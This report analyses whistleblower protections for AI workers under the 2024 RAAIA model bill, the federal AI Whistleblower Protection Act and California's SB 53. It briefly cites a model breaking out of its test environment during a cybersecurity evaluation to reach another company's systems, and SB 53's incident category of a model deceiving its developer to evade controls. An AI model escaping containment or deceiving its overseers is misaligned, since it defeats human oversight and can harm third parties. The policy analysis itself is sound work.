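# Whistleblower protections for AI workers in the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024

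## The 2024 model bill and its whistleblower section

The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (RAAIA) is a model bill, which is legislation drafted by an outside group for lawmakers to adopt in whole or in part. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published it in the spring of 2024. The bill would have set up a federal regulator for advanced AI, required developers to get permits to build and release the most capable systems, and, in section 17, protected workers who report violations or concerns. Congress never enacted it. California has since passed a statute, SB 53, that addresses the problem behind section 17, and members of Congress have introduced several bills that do the same.

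### How whistleblower law works

Most American workers hold their jobs at will, so an employer can dismiss them at any time and for any reason that no law forbids. Whistleblower statutes limit that power on the principle, explained in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* by the legal think tank LawAI, that a worker who takes evidence of wrongdoing to the right people should not suffer for it at work. Firing, demoting or threatening such a worker is called retaliation, and a report that meets the statute's conditions is called a protected disclosure. A worker who turns out to be wrong can still be protected, because the usual test is reasonable belief. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) defines this as what a reasonable person with similar expertise would have believed in the same position.

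Congress has passed whistleblower protections one industry at a time. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) lists aviation, food safety, environmental protection, nuclear power and mining; AI had no federal whistleblower statute when the paper was written. Workers at publicly traded companies can report securities fraud under the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts, but an AI worker who uses these acts has to present a safety concern as a deception of investors, for instance by arguing that the company broke a public safety promise. If the company had made no such promise, its workers would have nothing to report under these acts, even if its models were dangerous.

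State law has a similar gap. Forty-four states recognize a public-policy exception to at-will employment, which protects workers fired for a disclosure in the public interest. But according to Wilson and colleagues, courts have required the worker to identify a specific statute that the employer violated. California's general whistleblower statute, which LawAI ranks as the most important older protection for workers at frontier AI companies, also covers only disclosures about violations of law.

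Protections that cover only reports of lawbreaking leave out conduct that is dangerous but lawful, as 13 current and former AI company employees complained in their 2024 "Right to Warn" letter. Such conduct may be common with a new technology. LawAI gives the example of Napster, the file-sharing service of 1999. By the time courts had worked out whether its practices were legal, many successors had appeared. A law protecting AI workers who report lawful dangers would have precedents. Federal employees may report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety," railroad workers may report hazardous conditions, and Illinois protects workers who report what they believe in good faith to be a substantial and specific danger, as LawAI notes in a separate commentary.

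Anyone drafting such a law has to settle five questions.

1. **Whom does it protect?** Every statute covers employees. Contractors, advisers, board members and former staff are less certain, and in AI the gap matters because outside contractors do much of the testing.
2. **What may they report?** The narrow answer is lawbreaking. Wider answers add serious danger, or the breaking of a company's public commitments.
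3. **To whom?** A worker can go to the employer, to a government body or to the public. Ganz and Koch advise American lawmakers against protecting public disclosure, because it has no precedent in the United States.
4. **What remedy follows retaliation?** Back pay and legal fees are common. The burden of proof can matter as much as the money. Ganz and Koch favor a two-step rule: the worker shows that the report contributed to the punishment, and the employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way regardless. Speed matters too. Aviation workers complain to the Labor Department's safety agency, whose investigation of the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett's case took nearly four years.
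5. **Can a contract waive the protection?** A confidentiality agreement may forbid the very report that the statute protects, and an arbitration clause may keep the dispute out of court.

### The regulator, the tiers and the permits

Section 17 is easiest to understand alongside the duties that the rest of the RAAIA would have imposed. This account follows the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's section-by-section review of the bill, *RTFB*.

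The regulator would have been the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration (FAISA). The President would have appointed its head, subject to Senate confirmation. Nobody who had worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years could have held a senior post there. FAISA would have sorted AI systems into four tiers of concern, at first based partly on the computing power used in the final training run. This was measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

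Low-concern systems, those below 10^24 FLOP, carried no obligations. The developer of a medium-concern system, at or above 10^24 FLOP, had to register its training plan in advance and test the system every month. If the system reached 80% on any of the bill's listed benchmarks, it counted as high-concern, and the developer had to report the result and stop training. The high-concern tier also included systems with at least one capability that could pose major security risks and systems at or very near the frontier of AI development. The bill gave FAISA 12 months to define an extremely high-concern tier.

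The bill required developers of high-concern systems to get separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and deployment. A training permit covered only one system, and a deployment permit covered only one final version for one set of users. Panels of three randomly chosen judges, helped by private technical evaluators, were to decide applications within 60 days. They would have scored the developer's plans, including its prediction of how the model's capabilities would develop and its procedure for telling the government when training departed from that prediction.

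These duties matter for whistleblowers because section 15 set criminal penalties for breaking them. Felonies carried 10 to 25 years in prison, and misdemeanors carried six months to a year.

| What a worker might see the developer do | Grade under section 15 |
|---|---|
| Knowingly make a false statement in a permit application | Felony |
| Fraudulently claim that it intends to take safety precautions | Felony |
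| Train a system after FAISA refused the permit | Felony |
| Knowingly violate the conditions of a permit | Felony |
| Use or improve a frontier model without a permit | Misdemeanor |
| File a knowingly incomplete or misleading application | Misdemeanor |
| Intentionally sabotage a benchmark score to get less scrutiny | Misdemeanor |

Mowshowitz objected to how the bill graded some offenses. He thought that sabotaging a score was like lying on an application, "maybe worse," and should be a felony. He also objected that a developer that never applied for a permit risked a lighter penalty than one that applied, was refused and went ahead anyway.

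Almost all the conduct in the table is visible only to insiders, and in 2024 most of it broke no AI-specific law. The RAAIA would have made it illegal, which would have helped workers even without section 17. A worker relying on a state's public-policy exception could have named the statute the employer violated. California's general statute would have applied, as would the whistleblower exemption in the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, which, as Wilson and colleagues describe it, lets a worker give trade secrets to the government when they concern a legal violation.

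A regulator also affects how reports are received. In comments on California's draft report on frontier AI policy, LawAI (2025) suggested that proper handling of a disclosure might matter even more than protecting the person who makes it, and proposed a designated government hotline or office. This would also benefit companies, since their trade secrets would be less likely to leak to competitors. Ganz and Koch argue that people stay quiet mainly because they expect nothing to happen, so the receiving agency needs technical expertise and deadlines. FAISA would have had evaluators on call and the power to refuse a permit, but the published accounts of the bill do not mention any duty to answer a whistleblower.

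*What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, a post on Princeton's CITP Blog, argues that where regulation is thin, authorities depend on employees for the information they need to investigate. FAISA would have been a strong regulator, but it would have depended on employees too. Its tiers and permits relied largely on test scores, forecasts and plans that developers supplied, and officials would have had no obvious way to tell a false score from a true one.

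### What section 17 would have protected

The published descriptions of section 17 are very short. The Center's April 9, 2024 release, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, lists "Whistleblower protection measures for reporting concerns or violations" last among six key provisions. Mowshowitz gave the section a single line. Neither quoted the clause, and without the bill's text, these descriptions answer only part of one of the five questions.

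The Center's phrase for what a worker could report, "concerns or violations," covers more than lawbreaking. Section 17 therefore apparently aimed at the gap that most existing statutes leave open, and a worker could have reported a danger that no permit condition or criminal provision covered. How wide the protection was depends on what counted as a concern. If the clause required something like the substantial and specific danger in the federal employees' statute, it would have extended a familiar rule to a new industry, but it would have gone well past that rule if any sincere worry qualified. The Center's phrase fits both readings and gives no standard of belief.

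The release mentions neither employees nor contractors, so it does not establish whom the section protected. FAISA is the obvious recipient for a report, but the descriptions do not name it or specify whether a complaint to a manager or a letter to a member of Congress would have counted. They do not specify remedies either. Section 14 of the bill did let private parties sue, but Mowshowitz describes it as dealing with developers' duty of care and strict liability for their systems, which are separate from a fired worker's back pay. The descriptions also do not indicate whether a confidentiality agreement could have overridden the protection. For AI workers, that may be the most practical of the five questions, given the restrictive exit agreements that OpenAI was using at the time.

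### Reception

Mowshowitz wrote of section 17, "Whistleblower protections, yes, yes, obviously." In his summary, he listed strong whistleblower protections among the bill's core ideas that he strongly agreed with, alongside monitoring of hardware and training runs and criminal penalties for open defiance. He had more doubts about the agency's broad discretion and the emergency powers, which would have let the President suspend permits and seize model weights.

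Others rejected the whole bill. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint," meaning government rules that block speech before it happens. Mowshowitz replied that critics of this sort condemn every bill in the same terms, which makes their warnings hard to use, though he granted that their critiques often point to real issues. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute called the RAAIA the most authoritarian piece of tech legislation he had ever read, and pointed to section 6, on how FAISA would make rules. Mowshowitz partly agreed about that section and thought the drafters should remove one of its provisions. It would have treated a rule as new if a single threshold or penalty changed by 20%, even if Congress had already struck down the earlier version.

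A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *RTFB* objected that Section 6 let FAISA tighten its rules almost freely but required it to make findings before loosening them. The commenter also counted at least 50 measures in the bill without precedent in federal legislation and thought that trying so many at once gave the bill too many ways to fail.

None of these critics singled out section 17, the whistleblower section. They objected to the permits, the rulemaking and the emergency powers, so a lawmaker who agreed with all of them could still have passed section 17 alone. It would have been weaker on its own, though. If a court had accepted Duffield's argument and struck down the permit system, most of the offenses in section 15 would have been lost too. Workers could still have reported "concerns," but they would have had far fewer "violations" to report.

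### The Center's later proposals

Over the next year, the Center itself did much of the work of separating the whistleblower protections from the rest of the bill. It had first posted the RAAIA on March 11, 2024, in *Responsible Advanced AI Act*, as a counterpart to one part of an action plan by the consultancy Gladstone AI. By July it was offering Congress a far smaller package. *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) made three short proposals, on cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protections, to fit a legislative calendar shortened by the election. The whistleblower proposal would respect trade secrets and might pay people who drew attention to risks. Payment would have been a real addition, because a remedy for retaliation at best restores workers to the position they were in before.

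In January 2025, the Center's *CAIP Proposes 2025 AI Action Plan* proposed that workers be able to report a company that has broken the law, failed to keep its public safety commitments, or created a model with a risk of causing critical harm. The second category is the contentious one. LawAI observes that existing statutes covering dangers that are lawful consider how serious and likely the risk is, not whether the company violated its own policy. If protection depended on commitments alone, a company could reduce it by promising less. The Center's list mostly avoids this problem because a worker could rely on the risk of critical harm instead.

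The Center also rewrote its large bill. The Responsible AI Act of 2025 exempted developers who spend less than $1 billion on training, and it based deployment permits on independent private audits that a new Frontier AI Administration would review. Whistleblower protection is not among the six key provisions listed in the release from the Center for AI Policy (2025), nor is it in the summary on the bill's own page, *Model Legislation* (2025). This is weak evidence that the drafters dropped it, because the Center's March 2024 summary of the RAAIA didn't mention whistleblowers either, and that bill had a section on them. The emphasis did change. On its overview page for model legislation, the Center called the 2025 bill "relatively ambitious" by the standards of Congress and referred offices that wanted something easier to the 2025 Action Plan, where whistleblower protection came first.

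The fullest statement of the Center's position came in June 2025, in the joint paper by Wilson and colleagues. Claudia Wilson worked at the Center, and her co-authors came from three nonprofits: Psst.org and OAISIS, which help insiders raise concerns, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. The paper endorsed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley had just introduced, and it answered all five questions:

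- Protection should extend to contractors, subcontractors, unpaid advisers, board members and interns, and to anyone who helps a whistleblower find legal or technical support.
- Workers should be able to report violations of law, significant risks to public welfare and broken public commitments.
- They could report internally or to the government. Trade secrets could go to oversight bodies but not to the public.
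- Once a worker had made a basic case, the employer would have to show that the punishment was unrelated to the report. If the Labor Department had not decided within 180 days, the worker could take the case to a jury in federal court.
- No confidentiality or arbitration agreement could waive any of this.

The authors faulted the Labor Department's safety agency for handling aviation complaints too slowly, citing the Barnett case. A 180-day limit would give workers a way out of such a delay. The authors also wanted lawmakers to interpret "reasonable belief" broadly, accepting that some workers who raise an alarm will be honestly mistaken.

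The paper bases part of its legal argument on "Silicon Sentinels," a 2025 article in the *Liberty University Law Review* by Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, with F. Fehrenbach and M. Reddish. Wilson and colleagues cite it when they say that courts ask whistleblowers to name a specific statutory violation, and when they explain why outsiders know so little about AI companies. The reasons include fast-moving technology, opaque models, a shortage of technical staff in government, and distrust between Capitol Hill and Silicon Valley.

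Nothing in the published descriptions indicates that section 17 gave these later answers, even though the same small organization was behind both. The 2024 section may have covered contractors and voided confidentiality clauses, or it may have been only a paragraph stating a general principle.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose a developer hires a contractor to run a benchmark that measures how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The model scores 84%. Weeks later, the contractor sees that the developer's monthly report to the government gives the score as 71%. Nobody has been hurt, and the model is still in training. Her contract has a confidentiality clause, but she sends both figures to the government, and the developer ends her contract.

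The subject of the tester's report would have been the easy requirement to meet under the RAAIA. If the benchmark was one listed in the bill and the model was in the medium-concern tier, the true score would have required the developer to stop training and apply for permits. Deliberately understating the score looks like the misdemeanor of sabotaging a benchmark score, and repeating the lower figure in a permit application could have been a felony. Even if the developer had an innocent explanation, such as a second run under different settings, the tester would have kept her protection under the usual test of reasonable belief, provided she had no reason to know of the explanation.

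She could also have gone to FAISA, which would already have had the developer's report. The agency could have compared her figure with the report, asked for the test logs and halted the permit process. In April 2024 no such agency existed, and the same message would not have described an offense under any federal statute written for AI.

Her own position is much less certain, because she was a contractor and the descriptions of section 17 do not show whether it covered contractors. If it did not, she could have been right about both the score and the law and still had no claim for the lost work. The Defend Trade Secrets Act would probably have protected her from a trade-secret suit, since she went to the government about a suspected violation, but it would not have restored her contract. The descriptions also do not show whether the confidentiality clause could have been held against her.

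The reporter could instead be an employee who works on the developer's billing software and finds the two figures in a shared folder. Every whistleblower law covers employees, and nothing in the descriptions of section 17 limits protection to those who work in safety. California's general statute would also have helped her, because the RAAIA made the understatement unlawful. She has one advantage over a safety researcher. Employers sometimes argue that people who report problems as part of their normal duties have not made a protected disclosure, and that argument would not apply to a billing engineer. Her weakness is that she did not run the test and may not understand why two scores would differ. A dispute would probably depend on whether the figures gave someone with her training reasonable grounds to suspect a false report.

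## The AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025

Whistleblower protection was a minor item in the model bill of spring 2024. By the end of that summer, it had become a subject for separate legislation, mainly because of contracts OpenAI had asked its staff to sign.

### From exit agreements to a bill

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he was risking at nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after the press coverage, but the law had given Kokotajlo little protection.

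In June Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter. They objected that whistleblower law did not protect people who reported dangers that were legal, and complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns." They asked the companies for voluntary commitments, including an anonymous way to raise risks with the board and with regulators.

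In July whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to the authorities. They could complain because SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids companies to hinder anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the Commission. No equivalent rule covered workers who wanted to report a dangerous model to another agency.

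Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican with a long record on whistleblower law, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that year about the agreements. In May 2025 he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AIWPA). "Too many people working in AI feel they're unable to speak up," he said in a statement.

### What a worker could report

The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) opens with definitions, and two of them determine what a worker may report.

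An "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could let someone acquire "emerging" AI technology by theft or other means. Emerging technology means a system at or beyond the state of the art when the lapse occurs. An engineer who finds that outsiders could copy a frontier model's weights could report it without identifying any broken law. A trick that makes a chatbot give dangerous answers would not fit this definition, though it might fit the next one.

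An "AI violation" can take either of two forms:

- a violation of any federal law or regulation, related to or committed during the development, deployment or use of AI; or
- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

Both forms apply well beyond frontier developers. The bill's definition of AI includes machine learning in general and excludes only common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors. A bank employee who thought a lending model broke federal discrimination law could use the first form.

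The AIWPA creates no AI regulator and imposes no safety duties, so for safety concerns at a frontier lab, its protection for reporting dangers matters more than its protection for reporting legal violations. Section 17 of the model bill would have operated alongside permits and criminal penalties, so a worker who saw a developer hide a test result could have cited a specific offense. Under the AIWPA, the same worker has to identify a violation of existing federal law or show why the conduct is dangerous.

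Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that, during a cybersecurity evaluation, broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They write that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government. The danger provision is meant for such cases. It borrows the standard in the federal employees' statute, which courts have not read as requiring that a catastrophe has already happened.

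### Who could report, and to whom

The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. Employers may not fire, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist, harass or otherwise discriminate against them for making a protected report. The ban also covers "post-employment" terms, which matters to people like Kokotajlo, whose former employer still has power over their equity.

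A worker can report to a regulatory official, the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. The bill also protects reports inside the company to a supervisor or to someone the worker reasonably believes has authority to investigate or act. A reasonable belief is enough in every case. Its protections also cover workers who testify or assist in an official investigation.

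Without a dedicated AI regulator, a worker may not know which agency to report to. A government body that tests models but has no power to make or enforce rules might not count as "regulatory." Reporting to a member of Congress is legally safer, but the member may lack the technical staff to assess the report.

### Complaints, deadlines and remedies

Under the AIWPA, a worker who suffers retaliation first files a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. The procedure is based on the aviation whistleblower statute and includes the two-step burden of proof that Ganz and Koch favor. Once the worker shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the burden shifts to the employer.

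The aviation statute gives workers 90 days to file a complaint with the Labor Department, and the AIWPA sets no other deadline for filing one. If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the worker has not delayed the case in bad faith, the worker may sue in federal district court and ask for a jury. The bill bars suits brought more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after the worker knew or should have known the key facts, and it sets an absolute limit of ten years.

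Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, read this as giving the worker whichever of the first two periods ends later. The text doesn't say this explicitly, but their reading is probably right, because if the earlier date applied, nobody could sue after six years and the ten-year limit would have no purpose. But these long periods are of little use to a worker who misses the first deadline, because the bill allows a worker to sue only after filing a complaint with the Labor Department.

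A worker who wins gets reinstatement with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensatory damages, including legal fees. No contract can waive these rights, and an employer cannot use an arbitration agreement to keep the worker from seeking relief.

### Criticism of the danger provision

Most of the detailed criticism of the AIWPA comes from its supporters. Gitau and colleagues wrote their July 2026 analysis for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. They judge that the bill already meets most of the standards for strong whistleblower law.

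They object mainly to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond." The federal employees' statute protects a report of the danger itself. Under the AIWPA, they argue, a worker would have to show that the danger existed and that the employer's response was inadequate. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so an employer could point to any cosmetic measure and claim that the worker was not protected. They expect the courts to take years to settle the question, and they recommend deleting the phrase.

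The second hurdle exists, but it is lower than they suggest. The AIWPA protects reports about conduct that the worker "reasonably believes" is a violation, so she would need good grounds for thinking the response was inadequate, but she would not have to prove it. A cosmetic fix would not defeat her claim if a reasonable person with her expertise would have recognized that it left the problem unsolved.

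Timing is a bigger problem. Suppose an employee notices that a test environment is weak and tells her manager the same day. The company has not yet had a chance to respond, so on a literal reading she has reported a danger but no failure. A court might treat running tests in a weak environment as the failure, but she could not count on that when deciding whether to speak. The wording therefore protects employees least reliably when they give early internal warnings, which companies should most want to receive.

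Frontier models pose some dangers that their developers know about and manage, so an employer could reasonably want the phrase included to distinguish mismanagement from the mere existence of risk. Gitau and colleagues reply that "substantial and specific" was already a demanding standard. Their argument seems better, since the federal employees' statute has worked without the extra condition.

Sophie Luskin, writing on Princeton's CITP Blog, wants the bill to also cover breaches of a company's own safety protocols. Under the current text, a worker who reports such a breach has to connect it to a federal violation or a serious danger. Her change would give workers a clearer test because they could compare the company's conduct with a written document. But a company could weaken this protection by promising less in its protocols, so the change would work best as an addition to the danger provision.

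Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover violations of state laws on AI. States have legislated faster than Congress, so a researcher who reports that her employer is breaking a state safety law may have no claim under the AIWPA unless the conduct also violates federal law or poses a serious danger.

### People and actions left out

The omission of outside evaluators is more serious. Many work for independent organizations that test a developer's models under unpaid partnerships, and they may see the developer report test results selectively. Gitau and colleagues conclude that the AIWPA would not protect these evaluators against the developer because they are neither its employees nor its contractors.

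The bill would give the evaluators some protection. Its definition of an employer is not limited to AI companies, so an evaluator's own organization could not punish her for going to an agency or to Congress. But she would have no clear legal claim against the developer if it cut off her access or pressed her organization to remove her.

Grassley has dealt with a similar gap before, in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. He and Senator Patrick Leahy wrote its whistleblower provision and later protested that the Labor Department was reading it too narrowly. The department had dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary of the public company. Congress widened the provision in 2010.

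The AIWPA also does not expressly protect a worker who refuses an order she reasonably believes to be illegal, or one who helps a colleague prepare a disclosure. Federal employees have protection for both.

The bill's most contested omission is protection for public disclosure. The AIWPA would not have protected the signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter for publishing it. Gitau and colleagues would protect a worker who goes public after official channels have failed, when using them would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. They would exclude classified information. Two of them, Ganz and Koch, had elsewhere advised against protecting public disclosure. Gitau and colleagues acknowledge the lack of American precedent but argue that AI is risky enough to justify a new rule. Congress would probably find this amendment the hardest to accept, and the rest of the bill would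 work without it.

### Contracts, equity and visas

The AIWPA would make a confidentiality agreement unenforceable against a protected report, but it would not forbid companies from writing agreements that appear to prohibit such reports. A worker who does not know the law may believe the agreement and stay silent. Gitau and colleagues recommend copying the SEC rule on which the complaint against OpenAI was based, which would make it illegal to impose such a clause. This amendment would address the practice that led to the bill.

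Double back pay could also fall well short of what an AI worker loses. The analysis cites self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. The AIWPA does not mention equity, and a California appeals court held in *Shah v. Skillz* that stock options are not wages. Gitau and colleagues would name equity in the back-pay clause and protect workers on employer-sponsored visas, who can lose the right to stay in the country if they lose their jobs.

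Even under the worker-friendly burden of proof, it is hard to prove why a worker was fired. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Gitau and colleagues propose a rebuttable presumption of retaliation when an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of a report, as California law already provides. They also propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, because retaliation would otherwise cost a company only what it owed the worker.

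### The hypothetical case under the AIWPA

The contractor who reported the understated benchmark score would have much stronger protection under the AIWPA than under section 17 as published descriptions present it. The bill covers independent contractors, and her confidentiality clause could not waive her rights. No federal law would have required the developer's monthly reports, but knowingly giving a federal agency a false figure could violate the general law against false statements to the government. She could also argue that hiding a biological-weapons capability was a failure to respond to a serious danger. Her claim would be strong if she had sent the figures to a regulator or a member of Congress, and weaker if she had sent them to an office with no regulatory role. If a testing firm had employed her, she might have no claim against the developer. The billing employee would have the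 same protection as a safety researcher and could report first to a manager with authority to investigate, but she would still have to show reasonable grounds for her suspicion.

### Support and status

Grassley's original cosponsors were the Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz and the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, led the House version, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. In June 2025, 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the National Employment Law Project, wrote in support of the bill to Senator Bill Cassidy, chairman of the committee responsible for it.

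The committee did not act on the bill. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a bill-tracking page updated in June 2026, shows no step after the referral of May 15, 2025. On June 24, 2026, Grassley and Coons submitted an amendment to the Senate's annual defense bill that Sayidali and colleagues describe as nearly identical to the AIWPA. They count the amendment's coverage of contractors as an improvement, but the original bill covers contractors too. The Congressional Record (2026) lists the amendment as "ordered to lie on the table," which means senators could take it up later.

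They had not done so by mid-September. The House passed its defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate failed in a 50–46 vote to bring its version to the floor, according to POGO, a government watchdog group. Negotiators from the two chambers could still agree on a final text based on the House bill and the Senate committee's draft, and could add whistleblower protections. The text was apparently still open on November 12, when *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) reported on an effort to remove an unrelated provision.

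As of early December 2026, the AIWPA is not law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) note in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the current Congress ends in January, when Democrats take control. If the protections do not pass before then, supporters will have to reintroduce them.

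## California's SB 53

California has passed whistleblower protection for AI workers, though Congress has not yet done so. The California law, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It protects some workers who report dangers even when no law has been broken, but it covers far fewer people than its early drafts did.

### From SB 1047 to the signed law

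Before SB 53, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against mass-casualty harms. Section 22607 of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have barred developers from stopping or punishing employees who reported concerns to the state Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. The protection covered reports that a developer had broken the bill's safety rules. It also covered reports that a model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," even if the employer had broken no law and the model was too small for the bill to regulate.

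The bill counted corporate officers as employees, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on assessing or managing the risk. However, it took its definition of a contractor from another part of the Labor Code. The first draft of SB 53 apparently repeats that definition in full, and it covers firms, partnerships and similar bodies, and their responsible managers. A freelance tester working alone might therefore not have qualified. The bill's protection of a testing firm's employees was clearer, because it also bound the developer's contractors and let their staff use the developer's anonymous reporting channel.

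Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes his objections at length. He objected to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models, not to its whistleblower clause.

Wiener soon brought the clause back. The February 27, 2025 draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contained only a plan for a public computing cluster and whistleblower protections. It applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a model, and it kept the broad definition of an employee. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for an April hearing, described whistleblowers as often "the last line of defense" and recorded no timely opposition.

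Opposition came later, after Wiener had added safety and transparency duties based on a June 2025 report by experts Newsom had appointed. According to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, amendments made between September 2 and 5 limited the protections to employees with safety responsibilities and removed contractors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that this left auditors and outside red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, unprotected. Wiener later told the newspaper that he could not recall the details. Newsom signed the bill on September 29.

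| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, February 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Trained a model with over 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | Trained a model with at least $100 million of computing power | Trained, or began training, a model with over 10^26 operations |
| Workers | Employees, officers, some contractors and unpaid advisers | The same | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
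| Danger | Mass casualties, $500 million in damage, or comparable harm | Over 100 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| Misconduct | Breach of the bill's safety rules | False or misleading statements about the danger | Any violation of the Act |
| Outside recipients | Attorney General, Labor Commissioner | Attorney General, federal authorities | Attorney General, federal authorities |

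Lowering the threshold from 100 people to 50 made more dangers reportable, but other changes made fewer reportable. The February draft included any cyberattack that did enough damage, while the signed law includes only those a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight." The signed law also replaces a broad class of crimes with murder, assault, extortion and theft, and newly requires the harm to come from a single incident.

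### Who has the AI-specific protection

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) binds "frontier developers," defined by a threshold of 10^26 operations, 100 times the level where the RAAIA's medium-concern tier began. Frontier developers whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year are "large frontier developers" and have extra duties. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only two publicly known frontier developers as of January 26, 2026: OpenAI, which was also a large frontier developer, and xAI. The number has probably grown since, because developers keep training larger models.

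Within these companies, the new protection belongs to covered employees, those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." The whistleblower chapter lists four kinds of incident:

- theft of or tampering with model weights that causes death, injury or property loss;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and
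- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

It is unclear how many people this definition covers. LawAI points out that anyone in information security is in some sense responsible for the risk of stolen weights, so a broad reading could include a large share of a company's staff. A narrow reading could include only the part of the safety team that works on catastrophic risk. Until a court decides, an engineer outside the safety team has to guess whether the definition covers her before she reports a concern.

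### What they may report, and to whom

A covered employee may make a report if she has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the Act or that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must arise from a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or one of the listed crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share value does not count toward the $1 billion damage threshold.

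Workers can report breaches of the duties the Act places on developers. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) summaries of the risks from using its models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to OES within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though a statement made reasonably and in good faith is exempt.

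A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The Act does not define "federal authority," and LawAI warns that the term may exclude members of Congress, whom the AIWPA expressly includes. Neither law protects disclosure to the public.

She may also use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. The Senate Judiciary Committee describes a rule that officials must keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during their initial review. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law, although officials may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies. LawAI therefore goes too far in criticizing the external channels for having no confidentiality requirements.

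### Contracts and remedies

A frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. SB 53 is stronger here than the AIWPA, which would not forbid a company from writing such a clause. Developers must also tell covered employees about their rights, either through workplace notices or through a yearly written notice that the employees acknowledge. The chapter has no rule about arbitration agreements.

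An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the court may award her attorney's fees if she wins. The burden of proof shifts to the developer in the same way as under the AIWPA.

She can also ask for a temporary injunction, for example to keep her job while the case continues. She only needs to show reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the court must consider whether the retaliation would discourage her colleagues from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. This may be the law's most useful remedy for someone who would otherwise wait years for a judgment.

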